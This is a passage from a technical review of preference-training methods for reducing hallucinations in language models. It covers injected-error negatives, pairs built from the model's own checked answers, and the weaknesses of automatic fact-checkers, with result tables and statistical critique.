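In the human evaluation, two medical students reviewed only 50 summaries and could not declare a tie. If each rate is based on 50 comparisons, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 60–40 about one time in five, so the DPO result for Llama 2 is weak evidence. The 74% and 78% rates would be hard to explain by chance. GPT-4 both wrote the errors and graded the results. The other two automatic scores measure similarity to the reference, which is also the chosen text in training. They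 do not measure agreement with the clinical note.

### Preferring references to half-grounded text

Duong and colleagues tested *SCOPE* more widely, on seven datasets and three models. They fine-tuned a model on half of a dataset, then used DPO on the other half. The chosen texts were the human references, and the rejected texts came from the mixture decoding described earlier, in which a model without access to the source generates some of the words.

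Because the model has not trained on the second half of the data, what it contributes to the rejected texts should resemble what it writes for new inputs. Fine-tuning on only half the data lowered Llama-2-7B's score on XSum only slightly, to 56.2 on the verifier AlignScore from 56.4 with all the examples. The ordinary fine-tuned model in the main comparison was trained on the full dataset.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B. The first four tasks turn tables or lists of facts into sentences, and their scores come from an entailment model that penalizes both omissions and additions. The last three are summarization tasks scored with AlignScore. All scores are out of 100. Duong and colleagues adapted CLIFF to these larger models. In the last column, GPT-4 chose the more faithful of two outputs or declared a tie.

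| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | CLIFF | SCOPE | GPT-4 preferred SCOPE / ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToTTo (Wikipedia tables) | 46.4 | 46.7 | 51.9 | 35% / 18% |
| E2E (restaurant data) | 92.6 | 92.6 | 94.6 | 11% / 4% |
| FeTaQA (questions about tables) | 39.1 | 39.7 | 43.0 | 30% / 25% |
| WebNLG (facts from a database) | 79.4 | 79.9 | 83.4 | 30% / 14% |
| SAMSum (chat conversations) | 80.7 | 81.3 | 83.7 | 58% / 33% |
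| XSum (BBC articles) | 56.3 | 57.5 | 65.1 | 61% / 36% |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 46.9 | 45.6 | 58.2 | 75% / 3% |

SCOPE had the highest score on every task, while CLIFF barely differed from ordinary fine-tuning. The results for Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B were similar. The one clear exception was Llama-2-13B's score on E2E, which fell from 93.4 to 91.6.

Human annotators agreed with the automatic judges on ToTTo, the only task where Duong and colleagues used human evaluation. Five annotators compared 125 pairs of descriptions, 25 each. They rated SCOPE's description more faithful in 40.0% of cases and the ordinary model's in 15.2%, and called the rest ties. One table listed only a candidate (Ranil Wickremesinghe), a party and 48.43% of the vote. The ordinary model wrote that Wickremesinghe "won the presidential election", which the table does not support. SCOPE's model wrote that the candidate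 "received 48.43% of the vote."

The XSum result should be interpreted more cautiously. ROUGE-L fell from 34.9 to 27.6 with Llama-2-7B and from 36.3 to 24.6 with Mistral-7B. Some of this drop is desirable, since many XSum references contain details that are not in the article. But Duong and colleagues observe that SCOPE's summaries tend to quote the article directly. Quoting is an easy way to stay faithful, and neither AlignScore nor the instructions to GPT-4 penalize it.

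Another experiment suggests that XSum's references cause much of the unfaithfulness. Duong and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on general instructions instead of XSum, and the model scored 84.7 on XSum without SCOPE and 86.6 with it. Both scores are far above the 65.1 that SCOPE reached after fine-tuning on XSum itself. A developer who only wants faithful summaries would probably gain more from avoiding those references than from adding negative examples.

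The fall in ROUGE-L suggests that the negatives had an effect of their own. The references were the chosen texts, so a model that had only learned to imitate them better would overlap with them more. The effect of the mixing weight $\alpha$ also suggests this. On ToTTo, very noisy negatives returned the faithfulness score to roughly that of ordinary fine-tuning, even though the model still trained on the same references. Faithfulness and word overlap also fell at low values of $\alpha$, where both texts lose probability.

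The strength of the DPO constraint mattered too. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5, which holds the model closer to its starting point, lowered AlignScore on XSum from 65.4 to 57.5 and raised ROUGE-L from 30.7 to 33.8. The choice of preference loss mattered less. On ToTTo, replacing DPO with ORPO, another preference loss, lowered the entailment score from 49.9 to 49.3, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 46.0.

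### Mild errors, heavy errors and model size

In TrueBrief, Lakara and colleagues varied the injected errors themselves. They trained Qwen2.5 models to summarize news, with a $\beta$ of 0.5. The faithfulness score is the share of a summary's statements that GPT-4o finds supported by the article. With the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, the scores were:

| Errors in the rejected summaries | Faithfulness |
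|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 0.73 |
| Wrong names and numbers | 0.71 |
| Wrong names and numbers, mild additions | 0.77 |
| Wrong names and numbers, heavy additions | 0.71 |
| Wrong names and numbers, both mild and heavy additions | 0.74 |

Mild additions affect one sentence of the summary, and heavy ones affect at least half of it. Lakara and colleagues suggest that when the rejected text changes too much, the model learns to favor the style of the chosen text instead of its accuracy. This would fit the SCOPE finding that models learn little from very noisy negatives. Wrong names and numbers alone may have worked poorly for the opposite reason, that the two texts are too similar for DPO to separate cleanly, but the study does not test this. It also has no condition with mild additions and correct names, so the swapped entities may have contributed nothing to the best score.

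These differences are small relative to the noise. The score of 0.77 has a standard deviation of 0.04, as large as the gain itself. Ordinary fine-tuning scores 0.73 in the paper's main results but 0.75 in the table with standard deviations, and using the higher figure would halve the gain. Across seven values of $\beta$, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored between 0.634 and 0.651, with no clear trend.

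The test set may also have been small. An experiment on detecting errors in the same models' summaries used 100 articles. If the faithfulness scores also come from about 100 articles, and their standard deviation across summaries is about 0.2, each model's average has a standard error of about 0.02, so a difference of 0.04 between two models could easily be due to chance.

The gain shrank as the models grew:

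| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| DPO, one rejected summary | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| DPO, average of three rejected summaries | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.93 | – |
| DPO, three rejected summaries compared jointly | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.92 | – |

At 3 and 7 billion parameters, DPO scored the same as ordinary fine-tuning. Lakara and colleagues conclude that preference tuning helps small models most, but their metric leaves little room for a larger model to improve. Summaries that people had labelled free of hallucination averaged 0.97, so a model at 0.96 is already near the practical maximum. SCOPE did improve models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, on tasks where most of their scores started much lower. The injected errors may also have been too crude for the larger Qwen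 models, since Llama-3.1-8B wrote them and the researchers say a stronger model would have produced better data.

Another conclusion of the study is that one rejected summary works better than several. But the three rejected summaries had one, half, and all of their sentences rewritten with added material, so two of them were of the heavy kind that had performed badly by itself. The comparison changes the severity of the errors as well as the number of rejected summaries, and three mild negatives might have done as well as one or better.

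### Flipped labels and a margin of 100

The largest reported reduction comes from F-DPO, a method for general question answering without a source document. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that ordinary preference data can favor falsehoods. If the question is what the capital of Australia is, an annotator might prefer a confident sentence naming Sydney to the bare answer "Canberra", and DPO would then reinforce the error.

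The data come from a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. GPT-4o-mini labelled every response as factual or hallucinated, and a language model rewrote correct answers to include two or three subtle errors. Balancing left 45,000 pairs: 20,000 in which only the rejected response was hallucinated, 15,000 in which both responses were factual, and 10,000 in which both were hallucinated. If only the originally preferred response was hallucinated, the researchers swapped the two, a step they call label flipping.

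F-DPO also changes the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\bigr)$$

Here $m$ is the margin from the DPO formula. $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the rejected response is hallucinated and 0 if both responses have the same label. The main experiments set the penalty $\lambda$ to 100.

To see what such a large penalty does, consider how strongly the loss pushes the margin upward. This force is $\beta\,\sigma(\beta(\lambda\,\Delta h - m))$, so it is at most $\beta$. Chaduvula and colleagues do not state their $\beta$. With the common value of 0.1, the force as a share of its maximum is:

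| Margin reached so far | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO with a penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.99995 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.50 |
| 130 | 0.000002 | 0.047 |

At the start of training, the penalty only doubles the gradient weight. By a margin of 50, the weight in ordinary DPO has fallen almost to zero, while in F-DPO it stays nearly at its maximum until the margin approaches 100. At that point, the odds of the chosen text over the rejected one have grown by a factor of about $10^{43}$. For long texts, this change is spread over many tokens. If both answers have 200 tokens, the gap between their average log-probabilities per token has shifted by half a unit.

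The same formula explains why the exact penalty hardly matters once it is large. The initial force is 73% of the maximum for a penalty of 10, 88% for 20 and 99% for 50, so going from 50 to 100 cannot add much early in training. Chaduvula and colleagues found similar results across that range. The drawback is that the loss keeps rewarding a wider gap long after the model prefers the factual answer, and training can widen the gap by making both answers less likely.

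The penalty may also handle mislabelled pairs without flipping them. If the chosen response is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, $\Delta h$ is −1, and the force starts at 0.00005 of its maximum. If the test without flipping used the formula unchanged, those pairs had almost no effect on the model.

For the main test, GPT-4o-mini graded answers to held-out prompts from 0 to 10, and a score below 5 counted as a hallucination. The rates were:

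| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.082 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.154 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.432 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.068 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.116 |

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models, which supports the concern about preference data. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on all seven, but it left Gemma-2-2B slightly worse than before training. All the rates are multiples of 0.002, which suggests 500 test prompts. If so, Gemma-2-2B's increase from 49 to 58 hallucinated answers could be chance, but Qwen3-8B's drop from 212 to 42 is too large to be chance.

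The penalty contributed more than the flipping in most models. Qwen3-8B's rate was 0.302 with ordinary DPO, 0.280 with flipping alone, 0.150 with the penalty alone, and 0.084 with both. Qwen2-7B and Qwen3-8B have identical penalty-only results on all three reported measures, so one set may be a copying error. Gemma-2-9B did slightly better with flipping alone (0.064) than with both.

A serious weakness is that GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the answers. The test prompts came from the same pipeline, so F-DPO may partly have taught the models to give answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The labelling prompt was strict enough to classify vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated, and the grading was loose about what counts as factual. In one published example, the judge gave a factuality score of 1 to an answer that went along with a request for help in breaking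 encryption, and 9 to one that declined. Chaduvula and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 between the judge and human annotators on a sample of answers, but the overlap between training and testing remains.

The large gains also did not carry over to AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general prompts scored by the same judge. Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate rose from 0.017 to 0.030, and no other model's rate changed by more than 0.02. Most models had little room to improve on these prompts. Still, before training, Qwen3-8B's rate was 0.424 on the held-out prompts and only 0.017 on AlpacaEval, which suggests that something other than a lack of knowledge caused many of its held-out failures. The judge also rated 49% of its answers to the held-out prompts inadequately helpful before training and 12% afterwards, so part of the fivefold drop in hallucination probably reflects better answers in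 general.

TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, provides evidence that does not depend on GPT-4o-mini's grades. Qwen2.5-14B gave the single correct option the highest probability on 50.0% of 500 questions before preference tuning, 58.5% after F-DPO, and 47.2% after ordinary DPO. F-DPO also raised the score on a related measure that allows several true answers, from 0.357 to 0.531. When the model wrote its own answers, their word overlap with truthful reference answers fell slightly after F-DPO, from 0.315 to 0.306 on ROUGE-L and from 0.106 to 0.099 on BLEU-4.

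Chaduvula and colleagues plausibly attribute the lower overlap to shorter and more cautious answers. However, the multiple-choice test compares the probabilities of ready-made true and false answers, which is close to what DPO trains directly. The improvement shows that the model ranks such answers better on new questions, but does not establish that it writes fewer falsehoods.

It is also unclear how much the injected errors contributed, because Chaduvula and colleagues do not report how many of the 45,000 pairs contain them, and none of their ablations removes them. A direct test would train the same model twice with the same loss, number of pairs and balance of labels, once with injected errors among the rejected answers and once with only natural errors. A third run could use rejected answers that the language model had rewritten without adding errors. If that run did nearly as well as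 the one with injected errors, the model would be learning from traces of the rewriting and not from the false claims. A different judge should grade all three runs.

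## How are preference pairs built from a model's own checked answers?

Developers build sampled-and-verified pairs by checking the facts in several of the model's answers to the same question and pairing more accurate answers with less accurate ones. These pairs need no injected errors, but their quality is limited by the quality of the check, and most later methods try to limit the harm from a check that is too coarse or wrong.

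### From samples to pairs

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Split each answer into atomic claims, usually with a language model.
3. Check each claim, for example against Wikipedia.
4. Score each answer by the share of its claims that pass.
5. Pair higher-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones, and train on the pairs with DPO.

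Suppose a model writes four biographies of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, with these made-up results:

| Biography | Claims that pass | Claims that fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 0.60 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |

Four biographies make six pairs. B and C tie, which leaves five pairs, with A preferred to the other three and D preferred to B and C. Some developers keep only one pair per prompt, the best answer against the worst. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried both approaches in *FLAME*, and their models scored 44.9 out of 100 with one pair per prompt and 45.0 with many.

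The example also shows two weaknesses. First, D beats B even though B contains three times as many true claims, so this kind of training can shorten answers. Second, when A beats B, DPO raises the probability of A's two false claims along with the rest of A, and lowers the probability of B's nine true claims.

### Wikipedia or the model's own confidence

Tian and colleagues introduced this procedure for long answers in 2023. They collected ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people, and six answers to each of six questions about 150 medical conditions. This gives about 13,300 pairs of biographies and 13,500 pairs of medical answers before ties are removed. They trained 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2 and tested them on other people and conditions. They describe Llama 1 as writing the answers, so Llama 2 may not have been trained on its own answers.

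They scored the answers in two ways. The first, called FActScore, is the Wikipedia check described earlier. The second needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama 1 answers it 20 times. The score is the share of those answers that match the most common one. The question has to be precise because a vaguer one, such as "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", might split the answers between the cello and basketball. The score would then be low even if the model consistently answers "cello" when asked about the instrument.

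This second score measures how sure the model is of its usual answer, whether or not the claim matches that answer. In Tian and colleagues' illustration, a biography calls Ma a flutist. If the model answers "the cello" 18 times out of 20, the flutist claim still scores 0.9. The method therefore favors biographies that keep to subjects the model knows well, but it can miss a false claim about one of those subjects.

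The table shows the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer, and the share that were correct:

| Model and training | Biographies: correct / incorrect | Share correct | Medical: correct / incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, ordinary fine-tuning | 13.78 / 12.16 | 56.8% | 10.75 / 6.31 | 63.0% |
| Llama 1, Wikipedia scoring | 14.81 / 3.75 | 81.2% | 10.88 / 4.50 | 70.7% |
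| Llama 1, confidence scoring | 10.59 / 2.94 | 78.3% | 12.31 / 6.88 | 64.2% |
| Llama 2, ordinary fine-tuning | 12.19 / 5.19 | 70.1% | 11.75 / 6.75 | 63.5% |
| Llama 2, Wikipedia scoring | 17.06 / 2.00 | 89.5% | 12.53 / 3.47 | 78.3% |
| Llama 2, confidence scoring | 11.31 / 2.06 | 84.6% | 11.41 / 4.80 | 70.4% |

Wikipedia scoring produced more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones in all four comparisons. Confidence scoring removed about as many errors from the biographies, but it also removed some correct claims. The gains were smaller for Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had already trained on human preferences. Wikipedia scoring raised the model's share of correct claims from 74.8% to 83.1% on biographies and from 63.6% to 68.2% on medical questions.

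Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to select the pairs and to grade the results, so they also paid people to count the errors in Llama 1's answers. By the human count, accuracy on biographies rose from 58% to 85%, a gain as large as the one FActScore measured. On medical questions, people found a gain of 18 points, which FActScore overstated as 27.

### Why more accurate chosen texts can make a model less accurate

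Giving a model reference documents could make its chosen responses more accurate. Lin and colleagues tested this with biographies by Llama 2 (7 billion parameters). The model wrote the chosen biographies with access to retrieved documents and the rejected ones without them. For comparison, they also built pairs from the model's unaided biographies, ranked by FActScore.

| Llama 2 (7B) | FActScore | Correct claims | False claims |
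|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| No further training, with retrieved documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its unaided biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies written with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on ranked unaided biographies | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, written with documents over unaided | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The chosen biographies in the last row were far more accurate than the rejected ones, yet training on them increased false claims by more than half. Lin and colleagues explain that these biographies contain facts that are new to the model. A few hundred examples can teach the model to include an actor's date of birth without teaching it every actor's date, so it has to guess when it writes without the documents.

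The experiment doesn't show that unfamiliar facts were the cause, because the two sets of biographies may also differ in length and style. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *Mask-DPO* with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) when they added a reference document to the prompt only for the chosen answers. The share of correct sentences fell from 49% to 39% because the model wrote much more after training, and most of what it added was wrong. The number of correct sentences rose from 461 to 877, while the number of incorrect ones rose from 476 to 1,347.

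*FLAME* applies this lesson to a general assistant based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The model first classifies whether an instruction calls for facts. For instructions that do, the fine-tuning data contain the pretrained model's own answers instead of human answers, which may include facts the model did not learn in pretraining. The DPO stage combines two kinds of pairs, one ranked by how well the answer follows the instruction and the other by the share of its claims that pass a check. Lin and colleagues discard a factual pair if its two answers differ too much in how well they follow the instruction.

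FLAME raised FActScore on biographies from 42.3 to 47.9, compared with the same two training stages without the factual measures. False claims fell from 35.0 to 28.5 per biography, and correct ones rose from 24.6 to 25.9. On general instructions, a GPT-4 judge preferred FLAME's answers 51.2% of the time, so they were about as helpful as those from training without the factual measures. Training on factual pairs alone, after ordinary fine-tuning, gave a similar FActScore of 47.1, but the judge preferred those answers only 40.8% of the time.

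Even FLAME did not fully undo the effect of training the model to be an assistant. The pretrained model, shown five example biographies, scored 53.1, although it made only 15.3 correct claims per biography.

### Feedback on single facts and sentences

A score for a whole answer does not show which of its claims were wrong. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, suspected this is why training on biographies transfers poorly to other tasks. They trained chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on about 2,700 pairs of biographies, using DPO and four related losses. With DPO, Llama 3's score on new biographies rose from 86.4 to 91.9, but its accuracy on questions with a false premise, such as why Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (it was the 1921 prize), fell from 82.9% to 56.0%.

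APEFT adds preference pairs about individual facts. ChatGPT extracts claims from the biographies, and the model judges several times whether each claim is true. If the model is right only some of the time, APEFT pairs a correct judgement with an incorrect one. It leaves out claims that the model always or never judges correctly, so training concentrates on facts the model has only partly learned.

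Yuan and colleagues report an average improvement of 3.45%. Compared with training on whole-answer pairs alone, the mean score over four tests rose by 0.1 to 9.5 points for both models under all five losses. For Llama 3, nearly all of the gain came from short questions. Its scores on biographies and other long answers fell in nine of ten comparisons, while Llama 2's rose in all ten. With DPO, Llama 3's mean score was 76.2, still below the 78.2 it had before any of this training.

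Yuan and colleagues say the training transfers poorly because it barely changes the model outside biographies. As evidence, they show that it changed Llama 2's word choices about a third as often on open-ended questions as on biographies. Their explanation does not account for Llama 3's 27-point drop on false-premise questions, which is a large change in behavior. The single-fact pairs may help on those questions because they give the model practice in rejecting false statements.

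Mask-DPO addresses the false claims in chosen answers and the true ones in rejected answers. A hallucination detector called ANAH-v2 labels every sentence, and the loss ignores the sentences that would push the model the wrong way. The usual DPO margin becomes

$$m_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{i \in T_w} \Delta_{w,i} \;-\; \sum_{j \in F_l} \Delta_{l,j}$$

Here $T_w$ is the set of correct sentences in the chosen answer and $F_l$ the set of incorrect sentences in the rejected one. $\Delta_{w,i}$ and $\Delta_{l,j}$ are the changes in those sentences' log-probabilities since training began.

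Suppose training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer's correct sentences by 4 and of its incorrect sentences by 2. It also lowers the log-probability of the rejected answer's incorrect sentences by 3 and of its correct sentences by 5. The ordinary margin is $(4+2)-(-3-5)=14$, but half of that comes from raising incorrect sentences and lowering correct ones, which makes the model less accurate. The masked margin leaves those changes out, so it is $4-(-3)=7$.

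Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on about 8,000 questions and tested it on 177 others and on biographies. All scores are percentages of correct sentences or claims:

| Training | ANAH-v2 | FActScore, same questions | FActScore, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 19.4 | 30.3 |
| DPO without the mask | 68.4 | 23.4 | – |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5 | 25.6 | 39.4 |

ANAH-v2 also selected the training pairs, so its scores are probably inflated. The mask adds 9 points when measured with ANAH-v2 but only 2 with FActScore. ANAH-v2 also counted more correct sentences with the mask than without it (548 against 447), as expected if the loss no longer penalizes true statements. On biographies, false claims fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct ones also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2.

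Gu and colleagues also found that it helps to spread the training questions over more topics. With a third of the data, one question on each of 2,682 topics gave an ANAH-v2 score of 69.0, while three questions on each of 894 topics gave 65.0.

### Agreement between samples instead of a verifier

Checking claims with a strong language model is slow, and many subjects lack a good reference text. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) avoids the outside check by looking for agreement between the model's own answers. The method, ACPO, samples 30 answers to a question and treats each sentence as one claim. A small embedding model groups sentences with similar meanings. An answer gains one point for each sentence in a group of at least two and loses one point for each sentence that stands alone. The highest-scoring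 answer becomes the chosen response, and the lowest-scoring answer becomes the rejected response.

This score depends on what is stated in the answer, unlike Tian and colleagues' confidence score. If Ma is a cellist in most of the biographies and a flutist in one, the flutist sentence loses a point, as long as the embedding model separates the two. Building a pair takes 3.3 seconds, compared with 1,376 seconds when GPT-4 extracts and checks the claims.

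The comparison method, FactAlign, trains on individual claims that a verifier has checked against Wikipedia. These are the percentages of claims that FActScore found correct:

| Training | Llama 3 (8B), long answers | Llama 3 (8B), biographies | Phi-3-mini (4B), long answers | Phi-3-mini (4B), biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8 | 55.9 | 78.0 | 41.7 |
| FactAlign | 83.3 | 57.1 | 81.2 | 47.1 |
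| ACPO | 82.1 | 58.0 | 84.6 | 51.8 |

ACPO beat FactAlign in three of four comparisons and by 1.95 points on average. Phi-3-mini's biographies shrank from 88 claims to 67, which probably explains part of its gain. Llama 3's biographies grew from 61 claims to 68.

When Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure on the already trained Phi-3-mini, its answers became more consistent, but the share of correct claims in its biographies fell from 51.8% to 48.2%. They suspect overfitting. The model may also have become more consistent about false claims, which would show the limits of using agreement to measure truth.

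Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect* by looking for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 random samples and in its default answer. Across nine Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller ones did, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. A detector based on disagreement between samples had a ROC AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the consistent ones. Random guessing gives 0.5.

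An error that appears in all 30 answers is in both the chosen and the rejected text of a preference pair, so training does little to remove it. An error that appears in 20 of them is worse, because answers that contain it gain a point. A verifier from another model family could catch many of these mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) consistently repeated only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5 (14 billion) made consistently.

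### Summaries ranked by two imperfect metrics

For summaries, the source is already available, but automatic metrics are often wrong about whether it supports the text. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* combines two metrics that need little compute. SBERTScore measures how close the summary's sentences are in meaning to the source, and SummaC uses an entailment model. Their scores are on different scales, so instead of averaging them, the method checks which of two summaries scores higher on each metric. The pair enters the training data only if the same summary scores higher on both.

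This removed between 27% and 37% of the pairs, depending on the model and dataset. The benefit depends on whether the metrics make different mistakes. If each metric orders 80% of pairs correctly and their mistakes are independent, they agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of pairs, and $0.64/0.68$, or 94%, of those are in the right order. Metrics that are each right 70% of the time and share many mistakes could also agree on 68% of pairs, but only 79% of those would be in the right order. So the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell how many of the agreed pairs are ordered correctly.

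The two summaries in a pair are also very similar. One is the most probable summary that the model's search procedure finds, and the other is either the runner-up or the result of picking the most probable word at each step. The researchers reason that when the summaries differ less in style, the model has to learn from their differences in fact. With BART on XSum, training on the most similar pairs led to a score of 86.6 on the verifier AlignScore, compared with 72.0 for pairs with a randomly sampled summary.

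AlignScore had no part in choosing the pairs, though it is an entailment model like SummaC. The best results for each summarizer were:

| Summarizer | XSum, before | XSum, after | Reddit posts, before | Reddit posts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART (0.4B) | 61.9 | 86.6 | 84.9 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 59.7 | 75.8 | 89.6 | 93.8 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 86.1 | 88.7 | 91.4 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen (7B) | 82.5 | 83.2 | 89.1 | 90.9 |

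The largest gains on XSum went to BART and GPT-J, which had first learned from reference summaries. The other two models had received only an instruction to summarize and started with much higher scores. Discarding the disputed pairs raised AlignScore in 11 of 16 comparisons and lowered it in the other five, all with BART or GPT-J. For BART on XSum, discarding them added 6 to 8 points.

GPT-4o-mini rated the summaries written after this training better overall than those written before it in only 39% to 47% of cases, except for BART on XSum (51%). It tended to choose summaries with more detail, and the trained models leave detail out.

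### Where verifiers go wrong

A verifier can make many mistakes without spoiling the pairs, as long as the mistakes affect all answers equally. Suppose, however, that it finds evidence for familiar true claims but not for obscure ones. A biography with ten true claims, four of them obscure, then scores 0.60, while one with eight familiar true claims and one false claim scores 0.89. Training therefore favors the biography with the error.

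Missing evidence is common. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter verifier on 293 claims. Its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when it had to search large collections instead of at most a few dozen relevant passages.

Some errors would remain even with better search. With the small collections, the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that it should have called true or false, and in 33 of those cases it had all the evidence it needed. The model declined to decide in 15 of the 33, and automatic consistency rules overturned its verdict in the other 18. In one case, the model correctly reasoned that a claim about Labor Day was false but entered "supported" as its verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues recommend measuring these stages separately. In preference pairs, an undecided claim usually counts the same as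 a false one, so such failures penalize true statements.

Verifiers also accept evidence that they should reject. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that some verifiers relied on outdated or ambiguous evidence, or passed a claim with several parts when the evidence covered only some of them. In a hand check of 401 verdicts, *VeriFastScore* (2025) traces errors to passages about similar people or things in another time or place. It also left out some claims in about 29% of the answers, often claims near the beginning, so errors in those claims could fail to count against the answer.

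Splitting an answer into claims is also a problem because the score can depend on how the answer is split. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which different methods produced between 20.2 and 32.9 claims per biography on average. Its example is a sentence saying that an athlete won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. If only the year is wrong, the sentence scores 0 as a single claim but two-thirds when split into separate claims about the medal, the event and the year.

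A claim can also lose its context. In an example from *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), a claim about someone's comments omits that they came from one podcast episode about electric vehicles. The evidence then supports the original sentence but not the claim, or the claim but not the sentence. *VeriFact* (2025) has a language model add the missing context to each claim. This has to happen after the text is split into claims, because *DnDScore* (2024) warns that adding context earlier can repeat it in several claims and inflate the score.

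Giving the verifier the whole answer can also make it less accurate. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 1,913 claims from answers to questions about misleading Japanese social media posts. Adding the question and the full answer lowered the accuracy of all four open models. Even human annotators, with about nine web pages per claim, could not settle 29% of the claims. For 46% of the questions, the right answer can change over time, so a correct verdict may be out of date before training begins.

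All six models were also worse at checking claims that directly answer the question than at checking side details. Only a quarter of the claims answer the question directly, and a score based on the share of correct claims gives them no extra weight. For example, Niwa and colleagues ask whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan. An answer that wrongly says there is a fee, then adds nine correct details about emergency services, would score 90% and could easily become the chosen response.

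## Are a model's own errors better negatives than injected ones?

A model's own errors are probably better negatives than most injected ones, mainly because the model is likely to repeat them. But injected errors that the model might have made itself may work about as well. The evidence comes from scientific summaries, short factual answers and image descriptions. There appears to be no controlled comparison on long answers.

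### The case for each

Suppose a summarizer often dates the approval of the Ebola vaccine to 2018. Its own summaries will contain that date, so training on them as negatives can make the mistake rarer. A rule that swaps dates within the article would produce 2014, which the summarizer might almost never write. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that every model tended to give its own responses a higher probability than responses from elsewhere, in a test on 2,000 prompts.

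However, labels for pairs of sampled answers are less reliable, because both answers may contain the same error or the verifier may rank the less accurate one higher. The answers also differ in length, style and choice of facts, so the model learns from those differences as well as from accuracy. With an injected error, the developer knows where the error is and can be nearly certain which text is better, provided that the edit worked. The rest of the text can stay the same.

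Earlier results are mixed. The summarizer's own low-confidence outputs were among CLIFF's best negatives on XSum. In SYNFAC-EDIT, corrupting good summaries worked better than correcting poor ones, but many of the corrections were bad and the poor summaries came from a different model.

### What DPO does to an unlikely error

The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\bigr]$$

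where $m$ is the margin gained over the reference model. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows. Each training step moves against the gradient, so it pushes the chosen text's log-probability up and the rejected text's down.

A text's probability can fall by at most its starting value. Lowering the log-probability by 2 divides the probability by about 7.4. If the text started at 0.4, this frees about 0.35 for other texts. If it started at 0.0001, this frees less than 0.0001, and the model's output barely changes.

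Take a summarizer that has written "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in" and gives 2019 a probability of 0.60, 2018 a probability of 0.39 and 2014 a probability of 0.01. It computes these probabilities from a score for each word. When two summaries differ only in the year, the DPO gradient raises the score of the chosen year, lowers the score of the rejected year by the same amount, and leaves the other scores alone. The table shows the effect of changing the scores by 1:

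| Change | 2019 (correct) | 2018 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
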